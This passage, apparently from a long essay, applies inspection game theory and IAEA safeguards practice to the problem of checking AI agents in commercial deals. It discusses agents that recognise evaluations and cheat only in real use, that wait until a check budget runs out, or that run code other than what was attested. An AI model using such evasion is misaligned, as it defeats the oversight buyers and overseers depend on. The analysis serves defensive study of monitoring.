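A could use the same idea on B's invoices. Suppose A can estimate what each of 12 invoices should have been with a standard deviation of 10, the errors are independent, and B pads every invoice by 5. If A tests each invoice separately, with a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across all 12, it has about an 18% chance of catching B. Testing the total at the same false-alarm rate raises that chance to 53%, but A has to wait for the last invoice. When early detection matters and the operator can abandon a theft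 halfway, Avenhaus and Zamir have to solve the game numerically.

The handbook chapter by Avenhaus and colleagues treats inspection as a hypothesis test in which the inspectee can manipulate the data. It applies this to material accountancy and to data verification, where the inspector checks some of the inspectee's reported figures. Reviewing an AI agent's log is a form of data verification, since the agent may have written the log.

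### The IAEA's sampling formula

Inspectors can't measure every container in a large store, so they choose some at random. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula for the number of items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the fewest items a thief would have to tamper with to get a significant amount. If a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four, so D is 4. To have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those four, which makes β 0.1, inspectors must check 88 containers. They must check 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

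The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 87 here instead of 88. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact answer is at most three items lower in all cases relevant to safeguards.

The thief could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Six randomly chosen containers would be enough for a 90% chance of including one of the 80. But each of the 80 is missing only 5% of its contents, and a quick measurement might not show it. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between gross defects (all or most of the material is gone), partial defects, and bias defects (only a small fraction is missing), and it divides its sample among measurement methods suited to each.

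The chance of detection thus depends on both the chance of selecting a tampered item and the chance of recognising the tampering. If the inspectors check 88 containers but recognise an emptied one only 70% of the time, their chance of catching the thief falls from 90% to about 77%. For a single delivery from B, the chance of selection is the inspection rate y, and the chance of recognition is d.

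The IAEA had to put numbers on its objective before it could use any of this. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group identified four terms to quantify: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In the current glossary, a significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. The common verification levels are 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability low, such as at 1%. The targets for an individual state depend on an analysis of how it could acquire material for a weapon, and are part of an approach the agency keeps in internal documents.

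By the formula above, if the false-alarm rate is 1% and a false alarm brings the same penalty as a detected violation, even a 20% chance of detection deters a state whose penalty is at least 5.3 times its gain. A 90% chance deters when the penalty is only slightly larger than the gain. The IAEA does not make this calculation. Its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and adds only that it should rise with the agency's ability to detect. That is reasonable, because the agency can't know what a government thinks a bomb is worth. A buyer of data-cleaning services has a much better idea of what its supplier could save by skipping the work.

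### How many test runs are enough

An inspector that tests an agent's behaviour draws from an unlimited supply of possible runs instead of a fixed number of containers. If the agent misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, independently each time, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. For a misbehaviour rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so an inspector that sees 299 clean runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Engineers use the same calculation for physical products. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds the answer to 300 units tested on a vibration table.

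| Misbehaviour rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Whether these tests are worth running depends on how long A will rely on the same agent. If each run costs A 2, the same as a check in the running example, 299 runs cost 598. A would lose that much in about 1,200 deals with a B that cheated in 1% of them. The tests make little sense for a single purchase but may be cheap for a platform with thousands of buyers, provided they all deal with copies of the agent the platform tested.

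The calculation also assumes that the inspector can tell a bad run from a good one. If it overlooks a fifth of the bad runs, it needs 373 clean runs instead of 299. False alarms do more damage, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good runs has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 299 runs by a perfectly honest agent, and so of rejecting that agent. Somebody has to examine each flagged run more closely, or the inspector can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, in which case it needs 473 runs to make the same claim.

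The larger problem is that the test runs may not resemble the agent's real work. IAEA inspectors draw their sample from a list of the containers in the store, so a thief who has emptied four of them can't keep those four out of the draw. Nobody has a list of the situations an agent will meet. If B pads invoices only for customers who it expects will never check their bills, and no test includes such a customer, 30,000 runs will miss the padding just as 300 would. A varied set of tests will often be close enough to the real work to catch an accidental fault, but a counterpart that chooses when to misbehave can do so only in situations the tests don't cover.

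### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell tests from real use can behave well when tested and cheat at other times. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In an inspection game, it lowers d, the probability that a test detects cheating. Suppose A checks B with behavioural tests that would expose 80% of cheats, but B recognises half of the tests and behaves well in them. Then d falls to 40%, and the deterrence rate, the share of deals before which A must test B to deter cheating, rises from 25% to 50%. If B recognises three quarters of the tests, A must test before every deal. If B recognises more than that, even testing before every deal won't deter it.

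Alice has much less room for error. She can only refuse a deal, so g/f in her game is 5/6, and the detection probability has to be at least that high. If Bobble's AI recognises the sandbox more than one time in six and behaves honestly when it does, Bobble gains more by having it steal, however often Alice simulates it. A severe penalty can make up for a test that an agent often recognises, but refusing a deal is too mild a penalty to do so.

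In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to tell tests from real use. The best model scored 0.83, meaning that if shown a random test and a random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and the model did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone testing agents.

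A score of 0.83 can severely handicap the inspector if the agent is patient and cheats only when a job looks genuine. If the model's impressions of tests and of real work follow two bell curves of equal width, an agent that cheats only in the half of real jobs that look most genuine would cheat in about 9% of tests. An agent that limits itself to the most genuine-looking fifth would give up most of its opportunities to cheat, but it would cheat in only about 1.4% of tests.

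These figures are a worst case, because an agent may recognise a test without exploiting it. An agent that would have been honest anyway behaves the same in tests and in real work. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure may understate recognition, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. It also does not measure the share of tests in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved. Both measurements are from 2025, and more capable models may well be better at telling tests from real work.

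Checks on real work avoid much of the problem. If A examines a random sample of deliveries afterwards, then when B decides whether to cheat, it can't tell which ones A will check. The IAEA does something similar at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator puts its operating data in a "mailbox" almost as soon as it has them, which commits it to those figures before it knows whether anybody will look. Inspectors then arrive on a random date at short notice and compare the declarations with what they find. An agent could likewise send A a hash of each log entry as it works, so that it can't rewrite the log once A asks to see it. Checking after delivery doesn't help Alice, who has to find out before she hands over her money.

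### When the code shown is not the code that runs

An inspector can read an agent's code perfectly and still learn nothing useful if its owner runs different code for the deal. The IAEA had a similar problem with nuclear inspections. It used to concentrate on material at the sites that states had declared, until it emerged in the early 1990s that some states had undeclared material and activities elsewhere. Checking declared sites more often would not have helped, because inspectors can't find a hidden plant by counting containers at a declared site. In the agency's terms, it had been verifying that declarations were correct but also needed to verify that they were complete.

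After measuring what is in a container, an inspector can close it with a seal. The seal shows only whether anybody has opened the container since. Some seals have unique markings, while others contain electronics that log every opening and protect the record with cryptography. An intact seal saves the inspector from measuring the contents again, but it doesn't show what was in the container when it was sealed. The IAEA also insists on examining the container and how the seal is attached, since a thief might cut through the wall. Seals sometimes break by accident, so a broken seal doesn't prove theft, and the inspector has to measure the contents again.

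Hardware attestation is the closest equivalent for software. Some processors contain a secret key from the factory. When such a processor loads a program, it computes a hash of the program, signs the hash with the key and sends the result to whoever asks. If the hash matches that of the code an auditor has read, A knows that a genuine processor loaded that code. The hash can cover a model's weights too, so B's owner can prove to A which model it has loaded without revealing the weights.

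Like a seal, attestation preserves the result of an earlier inspection but can't replace that inspection. A program can have the right hash and still be dishonest. It may also take outside instructions after loading, which can change its behaviour without changing the hash. A also has to know that the deliveries it receives came from the attested machine, for example by requiring each one to be signed with a key that exists only inside that machine. Otherwise B's owner could attest one agent and have another do the work.

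The proof also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes an attack that used inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders, but in an inspection game the inspectee often has that access. Attestation is therefore more convincing when B runs in the data centre of a large company that has little to gain from helping B cheat than when B runs on its owner's computers.

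Without attestation, an inspector can look for traces of what actually ran. The IAEA does this through environmental sampling: inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories examine particles a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal materials or activities that a state did not declare. A similar test for AI compares a service's answers with those of the model its provider claims to use.

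*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. At 11 of the services, the answers were statistically different. Such a test can detect a change but not its cause, so these results don't establish that the 11 providers committed fraud. A provider may have compressed the model to save memory or set up its software differently.

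Auditors can also fail to notice that a provider has substituted a different model for the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on a service's text output do poorly when the two models are very similar or when the provider makes the substitution only some of the time. Occasional substitution is hard to detect partly because it takes many questions to encounter it. Even if a single answer were enough to identify the wrong model, an auditor would need 299 questions to be 95% sure of catching a provider that used it for 1% of requests. Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, because a provider that recognised the auditor's questions could answer all of them with the right model.

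None of these methods shows that B's owner isn't running something else elsewhere. The IAEA addressed the same problem for states with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The state must then declare more, including its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples there. If a state has both agreements in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activities, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion about a state in 1999.

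The agency draws narrower conclusions where it has narrower rights. India, Israel and Pakistan have placed only particular items under safeguards, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's finding for them covered only the items to which it had applied safeguards. Similarly, an auditor that has read only the code B's owner chose to submit can vouch for that code but not for everything the owner runs.

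A has one advantage over the IAEA because B gets paid only if A accepts its work, whereas a state with a secret plant doesn't need the agency to accept what the plant makes. A can refuse anything without a valid signature from an attested machine, so an undeclared substitute can't deliver. But this protects A only against violations that depend on A accepting the work. If B's owner copies A's customer records to another computer and sells them, B can still deliver the cleaned records on time with a valid signature.

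A therefore can't use an average detection probability for all the ways B might cheat. In the inner game of Avenhaus and Zamir, the operator picks the theft that is hardest to detect, and B's owner can do the same. Suppose A's checks catch 80% of skipped work but only 10% of leaked records, they raise no false alarms, and B would gain 20 from either violation. Checking a quarter of deliveries deters B from skipping work. Deterring it from leaking records would require A to check every delivery and the penalty for a leak to be at least 200.

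## Spreading a limited number of inspections over many encounters

So far A could check B whenever it wanted. Suppose instead that A has ordered ten deliveries from B and can check only two of them. B notices each check, perhaps because A asks for its log, so it knows how many A has left and can cheat without risk once A has used both.

Dresher's 1962 game has the same structure, with m inspections to spread over n encounters. The inspectee plans at most one violation, and an inspection reveals it only if both happen in the same encounter. The game ends if the inspector catches the violation.

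### Two encounters and one check

The smallest version has two encounters and one check. B gets 1 for cheating undetected, −1 for getting caught and 0 for complying, and A loses whatever B gains. The table shows B's payoffs for each combination of choices in the first encounter.

| | B complies first | B cheats first |
|---|---|---|
| A checks the first encounter | 1 | −1 |
| A saves its check | 0 | 1 |

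If B complies in the first encounter and A uses its only check there, B cheats in the second encounter and gets 1. If A saves the check, it will certainly use it in the second encounter, so B complies again and gets 0.

Let p be the probability that A checks the first encounter. If B complies first, it gains p on average. If B cheats first, it gains (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. These are equal when p is 1/3. By the same reasoning, B cheats in the first encounter one time in three, and its expected gain is 1/3 overall. A holds its check back two times out of three because using it early lets B cheat unchecked in the second encounter.

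### The general solution

von Stengel extends Dresher's game to any number of planned violations, each with its own reward. He solves it one encounter at a time, because every encounter leads to a smaller game of the same kind. Suppose B plans one violation worth 1, and getting caught leaves it b below what it would get by complying. Write w(n, m) for B's expected gain with n encounters to go and m checks left. B's payoffs in the next encounter are then:

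| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | w(n − 1, m − 1) | −b |
| A does not check | w(n − 1, m) | 1 |

The recursion ends when A has no checks left (w = 1) or has enough for every remaining encounter (w = 0). If B plans further violations, the bottom right cell also includes the payoff B expects from the rest of the game.

Von Stengel's solution uses the function

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

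where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. A checks the next encounter with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), and a B with one planned violation expects C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m). For two encounters, one check and b = 1, s(2, 1) is 3 and s(1, 0) is 1, which gives the 1/3 found above.

In the running example, B gains 20 by cheating undetected and ends at −80 if A catches it, so b is 80/20 = 4. With ten deliveries and two checks, s(10, 2) is 16 + 40 + 45 = 101. A checks the first delivery with probability 13/101, or about 13%. B's expected payoff is 36/101 of the reward of 20, or about 7.1.

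In a single encounter, a 20% chance of a check was enough to deter B. When A has fewer checks than deliveries left, it always checks with a probability below 20%, because it has to save checks for later. Otherwise B would do even better by waiting. For example, with one check left and two deliveries to go, A checks the first delivery one time in six.

### Waiting for the budget to run out

A could use about the same number of checks without letting B wait for them to run out. Suppose A checks each delivery with an independent probability of 20%. It then makes two checks in ten deliveries on average. Because 20% is the deterrence rate, B gains nothing on average by cheating, however long it waits.

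The table compares this rule with three ways of using exactly two checks. The comparison isn't von Stengel's, although the 7.1 comes from his formula. The other figures are simple arithmetic on A and B's payoffs.

| How A chooses what to check | Can B see past checks? | What B expects from one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Draws two of the ten deliveries at random | No | 0 |
| Draws two of the ten deliveries at random | Yes | 16 |
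| Follows von Stengel's schedule | Yes | 7.1 |
| Gives each delivery an independent 20% chance | Yes | 0 |

The figure is 16 because B can comply until both checks have happened and then cheat. This works unless one of the two checks falls on the last delivery, which happens 20% of the time. Von Stengel's schedule leaves a check for the last delivery 64% of the time, which makes waiting much less attractive.

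B can profit from counting checks only because it is also free to comply. Ferguson and Melolidakis note that if the violator has to act at some point, the players can ignore everything they learn along the way. After a check on the first delivery, a random draw leaves B a 1 in 9 chance of a check on each later one. Without a check on the first, the chance is 2 in 9. If B must cheat once, it can't always avoid the higher risk, and its average risk stays at 20%. If B can choose to comply, it cheats after early checks and complies otherwise. Avenhaus and Krieger find no difference between a fixed number of inspections and the same number on average, but this is consistent with B's advantage because the operator in their model has to commit a violation.

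Switching to the independent 20% rule works better than adding checks to a fixed total. With exactly three checks in ten deliveries, B still expects to gain 3.2. With four it expects 1.1, and only checking all ten brings its expected gain to exactly zero. B also gains more if it can cheat repeatedly. With two checks and no limit on the number of violations, it expects to gain 23.8 over the ten deliveries, while under the independent 20% rule its expected gain is still zero.

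The drawback of independent draws is that A can't be sure how many checks it will make. In about a third of batches of ten it will make three or more, and in 3% it will make five or more. Over 1,000 deliveries, though, the total will usually fall between 175 and 225, so a buyer with many deals can treat the cost as fixed. A firm cap does little harm if it is well above the average. If A stops after five checks in any batch, it makes just under two per batch on average, and B can expect to gain only about 0.4 by waiting for the cap.

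Ferguson and Melolidakis study a version in which catching a violation doesn't end the game. Their smuggler has truckloads of toxic waste and each day can dump one in the river or pay to dispose of it legally. If there are as many truckloads as days, the inspector's best plan is to inspect with the same probability every day until it has no inspections left. That probability is the cost of legal disposal divided by the loss from getting caught, which is the ratio g/f from the single encounter. With 20 days, one inspection and a ratio of 1/2, the inspector has an even chance of using its only inspection on the first day. Applied to A and B, this plan is the 20% rule with a hard stop after two checks. B expects to gain 48 over ten deliveries, all of it because A stops checking.

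Counterparts that share information can work out how many inspections are left. Guzman, Riffo and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Stackelberg Game for Dynamic Inspection Problems*, model an inspector that can visit only a few members of a group, none of them twice, while the members tell one another about each visit. A buyer with two checks for ten suppliers has the same problem if the suppliers tell one another about checks, which copies of one agent could do almost instantly. If the buyer makes a separate, independent random draw to decide whether to check each supplier, the suppliers learn nothing about their own chances from hearing about other checks.

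### What the inspector does not need to know

In Dresher's game, A learns nothing about the deliveries it doesn't check, so it may not know whether B has already cheated. A can act as if the violation were still to come, because if B planned one violation and has got away with it, A's remaining checks have no effect on the outcome.

Von Stengel shows that the same holds when B plans several violations. His formula for the inspection rate depends on n, m and b, but not on how many violations B still plans or on their rewards. Dresher had solved the game for a single violation and for as many violations as possible, but had not worked out the inspection rates. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had done so, he would probably have noticed that the rates are identical in the two cases.

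The result depends on the penalty being the same multiple of the reward for every violation. Suppose B is copying A's customer records in two batches. The first batch is worth 20, and the second, which completes the set, is worth 60. If the penalty is four times what B would have gained from the batch, b is 4 for both, and A checks at the same rate whether or not B already has the first batch.

Now suppose B forfeits a deposit of 80 in either case. Then b is 4 for the first batch but only 4/3 for the second. With two deliveries and one check left, A should check the first delivery 17% of the time if B has nothing yet, and 30% if B already has the first batch. The simple solution no longer applies because A doesn't know which is true. Maschler asked von Stengel in 1991 whether the simple solution could still help in such cases, and the 2016 paper leaves the question open. A platform could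 avoid the problem by setting fines as a multiple of the gain instead of using a fixed deposit.

### Announcing the schedule does not stop late cheating

In a single encounter, A could remove all cheating by announcing its inspection rate. An announcement achieves less when the number of checks is fixed. Von Stengel finds that the inspector commits to the same probabilities it would have used in secret, and that the inspectee then complies until the inspections run out. After that, the inspectee cheats at every opportunity, up to the number of violations it planned.

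B's expected gain is still 7.1, but A benefits because B no longer cheats while checks remain. A loses 50 from a missed cheat and 10 from a caught one. Excluding losses from the checks themselves, A expects to lose 41.8 over the ten deliveries if it chooses in secret and 17.8 if it announces its schedule. If A instead announces an independent chance of just over 20% of checking each delivery, B never cheats and A's only loss is from the checks, about 4 in total.

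A therefore benefits more from a promise about how often to check than from one about how many checks to make. Von Stengel similarly suggests that an arms control treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device instead of fixing their number. Quotas are easier to negotiate and budget for, but a party that can see how many inspections remain also learns when it is safe to cheat.

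### When a late catch is worth less

In Dresher's game, a check on the fifth delivery reveals nothing about the fourth. But many violations leave lasting traces. Plutonium that goes missing in March is still missing in June, and a log that B can't edit keeps a record of what B did. An inspector can find such a violation at any later check, but the violation may have caused harm by then.

In one of the two models Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish, the inspector succeeds only if it finds the violation within a critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies deterrence under such a deadline. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long it takes to turn material into weapon components, and they range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. For an AI agent that pays its suppliers, the deadline might be the last day it can reverse a payment.

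In the other kind of model, every extra day of delay helps the violator. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) makes both sides' payoffs proportional to the time between the start of a violation and its detection. A thorough inventory at the end of a period, such as a year, always finds the violation, and the inspector can add k interim checks. A violator starts either at the beginning of the period or immediately after an inspection.

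If interim checks are perfect, the inspector should space them evenly. With one check at mid-year, a violation lasts half a year whether it begins at the start of the year or just after the check. With k evenly spaced checks, it lasts 1/(k + 1) of the period. Less reliable checks should come earlier. If a single interim check detects a violation only 80% of the time, the inspector should make it 44% of the way through the year, and a violation then lasts 56% of the year on average.

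A can use this to work out how many checks it needs. Suppose B can sell access to A's customer database for 10 a day during a 30-day contract, and loses 80 when A finds out. With only a final audit, B would make 300 − 80 = 220. Two perfect interim checks would limit the sales to ten days, but B would still make 20. With three, B could sell for only seven and a half days and would lose 5 overall, so it complies.

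False alarms complicate the mathematics of timing inspections but have little effect on the best dates. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) solve the case of two interim checks and find the effect small enough for planners to ignore. They also find that the inspector can fix both dates at the start or choose the second after the first, without changing its best dates or either side's payoff. But if checks are poor enough, adding more of them doesn't deter violations. In a numerical example from their later monograph, each check detects a violation 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and no number of interim checks makes the operator comply.

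### What surprise is worth

In Avenhaus and Canty's model, the inspector loses nothing by publishing its inspection dates, although people usually expect unannounced inspections to deter better. The violator starts either at the beginning or right after an inspection, so its payoff depends only on the average wait until the next one, whether the dates are fixed or random.

Surprise does help if the violator has to plan in advance and can't react to the checks. With one perfect check, the inspector's best plan is to pick a random moment in the first 63% of the period, with later moments more likely. No matter when in that span the violation starts, it lasts 37% of the period on average, compared with 50% when the violator can wait for the check. Avenhaus uses inspections over time as an example of how sensitive the best strategy is to a model's assumptions. Surprise visits are hard to organise,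 and they burden the operator, who has to accommodate them at short notice.

Software can react to a check immediately, so an unpredictable date doesn't help A much if B sees the check happen. Hiding the check from B helps more. If A can read B's logs without B knowing, one check achieves the 37% instead of the 50%.

A published timetable is safe only if B can't remove the evidence before the next check. If B can restore the missing money the night before an audit, or if its violations leave no trace, A has to keep the dates secret. Otherwise, if B knew that A would check the fifth invoice, it would pad the fourth and sixth instead. Logs that B can't alter let A find violations later that it would otherwise have to catch in the act, so regular checks are enough.

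### Checking a trusted partner less

After fifty clean deliveries, A might reasonably want to check B less often. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, model this kind of relationship between a funder and an agency that receives its grants. Some agencies always carry out the funded project, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. In each round, the funder can refuse the money, pay without auditing, or pay under an audit programme that may or may not inspect the project. The agency sees the funder's choice before deciding what to do with the money.

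Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct an equilibrium in which the funder's behaviour depends on the agency's reputation, meaning how likely the funder thinks the agency is to be reliable. The funder refuses to fund agencies with poor reputations and always audits those with middling ones. An opportunist with a middling reputation sometimes does the work and sometimes steals the advance. The first audit either exposes it and ends the funding, or raises its reputation to a threshold at which the funder starts to skip audits. From then on, the opportunist does the work whenever the audit programme is running and steals every unaudited advance.

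Suppose, for illustration, that a completed project is worth 100, funding it costs 60 and the audit programme costs 10. The programme inspects half the projects it covers, and both sides value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. The threshold is then 90%. If 60% of agencies are reliable at the start, an opportunist does the work only one time in six until its first inspection, so most opportunists lose their funding at that inspection. Those that pass receive 22% of their later advances without an audit and steal all of those. They can do this indefinitely and keep a clean record, because they behave well whenever they are inspected.

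Cheaper audits do not solve this. If the programme costs 5 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 95% and fewer opportunists get past the first inspection. The funder is better off, but the share of possible projects completed in the long run falls from 65% to 62%, because agencies that lose their funding do no work. An agency whose reputation starts above the threshold never faces an audit, and if it is an opportunist, it steals every time.

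So relaxing checks does encourage cheating in this model, but two of its assumptions make the problem worse than it need be for A and B. First, the model assumes that the agency knows when the audit programme is off. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov acknowledge that their equilibrium would not hold if the funder could conceal this, and A can conceal it by keeping its draws hidden until the work is done. Second, the model assumes that an opportunist earns nothing from honest work. It behaves under audit only because it hopes to steal later, so the funder has to leave it some opportunities to steal. A supplier that profits from honest deals has a better reason to want the relationship to continue.

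A can check a long-term partner less often if the partner would lose future profit by being caught cheating. Suppose B earns 5 on each honest delivery, and A will stop buying from B after catching it once. If B expects 20 more deliveries, getting caught costs it another 100 in lost profit. This raises the penalty f from 100 to 200, so a 10% inspection rate is enough to deter B. The required rate is 13.3% with ten deliveries to come and 20% at the last delivery.

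How often A needs to check B thus depends on how much future business B still has to lose, and B's clean record matters only if it makes further business more likely. A rule that lowers the rate after every clean delivery leads A to check too rarely near the end of a contract. If A has cut its checks to 10% and then tells B that the contract will not be renewed, B gains by cheating on the remaining deliveries.

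## Populations of agents that inspect, trust or cheat

The agents so far have planned ahead or at least kept records of their deals, but many deployed agents may do neither. An owner whose agent earns little can replace it with a copy of one that earns more, so profitable behaviour spreads even if nobody understands why it is profitable. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. The equilibrium rates from the single encounter, x* = c/r and y* = g/f, become shares of a population instead of probabilities that one agent chooses.

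### Why the rates circle the equilibrium

Take a large population of buyers like A and a separate one of suppliers like B. Each supplier always cheats or is always honest, and each buyer always inspects or never does, until it copies a member of its own population that earns more. Let x be the share of suppliers that cheat and y the share of buyers that inspect. If agents copy faster the bigger the difference in payoff, the shares follow the replicator equations:

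dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − fy)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − c)

The last bracket in each line is the payoff difference, which is 20 − 100y for cheating and 40x − 2 for inspecting. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are there because copying requires some agents of each type.

When 5% of suppliers cheat and 20% of buyers inspect, both brackets are zero and nothing changes. But a population that starts elsewhere never reaches that point. If 10% of suppliers cheat and 20% of buyers inspect, inspecting is profitable, so it spreads and cheating starts to fall. By the time cheating is down to 5%, inspection has reached 25%. Cheats are still losing money, so their share keeps falling, to about 2%. By then buyers catch too few cheats for inspecting to be worthwhile. Inspection drops to about 16%, cheating recovers to 10%, and the cycle repeats.

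The growth of cheating depends only on how many buyers inspect, and the growth of inspection only on how many suppliers cheat. Neither share slows its own growth near the equilibrium, so the system behaves like a pendulum without friction. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive a quantity that stays constant as the shares change, which for A and B is y²⁰(1 − y)⁸⁰x²(1 − x)³⁸. A disturbance moves the population to a different loop, where it stays. They call the loops stable limit cycles, but strictly, a limit cycle would attract nearby paths.

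Over a complete loop, cheating and inspection average exactly 5% and 20%. The share of inspecting buyers ends each loop where it began, so inspecting must do as well on average as not inspecting, which happens only if cheating averages c/r. Buyers also lose an average of 2.5 per deal, as they would at the equilibrium. The penalty paradox therefore still holds in a large population that never settles down.

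### Small populations, where strategies can die out

In a small population, chance pushes the strategies' shares from loop to loop until some strategy disappears. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 inspectees and 100 inspectors. At each step, a random inspectee plays a random inspector, and a second random pair does the same. If the second inspectee earned more than the first, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The inspectors follow the same rule. Because agents only copy strategies already used in their own population, a strategy that dies out can't return, and every run ends with one strategy left on each side.

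The simulations ran each setting 100,000 times, starting with half the inspectees cheating and half the inspectors inspecting, with c/r at 25%. Very heavy penalties nearly always eliminated cheating. The penalty doesn't change the equilibrium rate of cheating, but it changes the shape of the loops. From this starting point, a heavy penalty first drives cheating almost to zero, and among 1,000 inspectees the last few cheats can easily vanish by chance. In an infinite population some cheats would survive, and cheating would later rise to nearly 100% in the same loop.

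Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from cheating eliminated it too. Such a weak penalty deters cheating only if nearly every inspector inspects, so the loop passes close to universal inspection. Once every inspector inspects, cheating loses a little on average and slowly dies out. Cheats were most likely to take over at penalties in between, so the effect of penalties is U-shaped. Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that policy should aim for a penalty at one of the extremes.

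That advice seems to rest on features of the model that agents may not share. The heavy-penalty result depends on inspectors adapting slowly. Both populations copy on the same scale, so a large penalty makes inspectees react fast while inspectors, with only a few points at stake, hardly change. In the simulations, a penalty of only 10 points did not reliably suppress cheating, even when it was ten or more times the gain. Buyers that recalculate their inspection rate every night would not adapt this slowly.

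Both results also depend on pure imitation with no new strategies, or mutations. Each possible ending is open to a newcomer:

- If everyone is honest and nobody inspects, one new cheat earns more than all the other inspectees, and they copy it.
- If everyone cheats and nobody inspects, one new inspector earns more than the others.
- If everyone cheats and everyone inspects, an honest newcomer does better.
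- If everyone is honest and everyone inspects, an inspector that stops saves the cost of its checks.

With occasional newcomers, the population moves through these four states in order. Under the same copying rule, if newcomers are very rare and any agent is equally likely to become one, the population spends half its time in states where every inspectee cheats, whatever the penalty. This is because two of the states last until an inspectee tries something new and two until an inspector does, and each pair includes one state in which all inspectees cheat. The penalty affects only how fast the population moves between states. In a very large population, by contrast, a low, steady rate of random switching turns the loops into an inward spiral, and the shares settle near the equilibrium.

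Pure imitation matters even more when inspectors are very rare. One inspectee and one inspector get a chance to copy at each step, so a handful of inspectors all adopt the same behaviour before the level of cheating has changed much. If cheating starts above c/r, inspecting has the higher payoff, so every inspector ends up inspecting and cheating dies out. If it starts below c/r, they all stop inspecting and cheating spreads to everyone. The penalty and the gain from cheating don't affect which outcome occurs. With A and B's payoffs, c/r is 5%, so a market that starts with 10% cheats would become honest and one that starts with 3% would end up entirely dishonest.

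Ishikawa and Fontanari find that the starting level hardly matters once inspectors are less scarce. A single mutation would also undo the bad outcome, because when every seller cheats, a lone inspector would earn 38 more per deal than buyers that don't inspect, and the others would copy it. Someone has to supply that inspector, so a platform could keep one buyer that always inspects, regardless of what it earns, for the others to copy.

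### One inspector facing many imitators

The circling stops if the inspector calculates its best inspection rate instead of imitating. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a single inspector that sees how much cheating there is and immediately switches to that rate, while a large population of inspectees keeps imitating. In their model, each further check costs the inspector more than the last.

The earlier version of A whose checks cost 5y² per deal fits this description. It inspects at four times the rate of cheating. When 10% of suppliers cheat, it inspects 40% of deliveries, so cheats lose 20 on average and their number falls. When 3% cheat, it inspects 12%, so cheats gain 8 on average and their number grows. Inspection returns to 20% exactly when cheating returns to 5%, so neither rate overshoots. Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is stable for any cost of this shape.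 A platform comes close to their inspector if it audits all its suppliers and knows the true rate of cheating, but working from last month's logs adds a delay that could bring back some of the overshooting.

They also consider an inspector that plans ahead, allowing for its effect on future cheating. It has the same rest point as the short-sighted inspector, but reaches it only by steering on to one particular path. The rest points probably match because this inspector collects the fines. At the deterrence rate, the fines exactly match its losses from undetected cheating, so it gains nothing by pushing cheating lower. A collects no fine, and even at a 20% inspection rate it loses 42 on average from each cheat, before the cost of checks. If A planned far enough ahead, it would hold its rate slightly above 20% until cheating had died away.

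If each further check costs less than the last, the paths spiral away from the rest point, and the inspector swings between hardly checking and checking strictly. Checks on AI agents may well have costs like this, because the first run requires building a test environment and later runs need only computing power.

Another version adds social norms, which make people uncomfortable about cheating when few others do it, and less so as it spreads. The population can then have a low-cheating and a high-cheating equilibrium under the same fine. An inspector can cut the fine for a while with little effect, until cheating suddenly jumps to the higher level. To bring cheating back down, the inspector has to raise the fine well above its original level. Software may feel no discomfort, but something similar could happen if buyers drop a dishonest supplier only while honest ones are easy to find.

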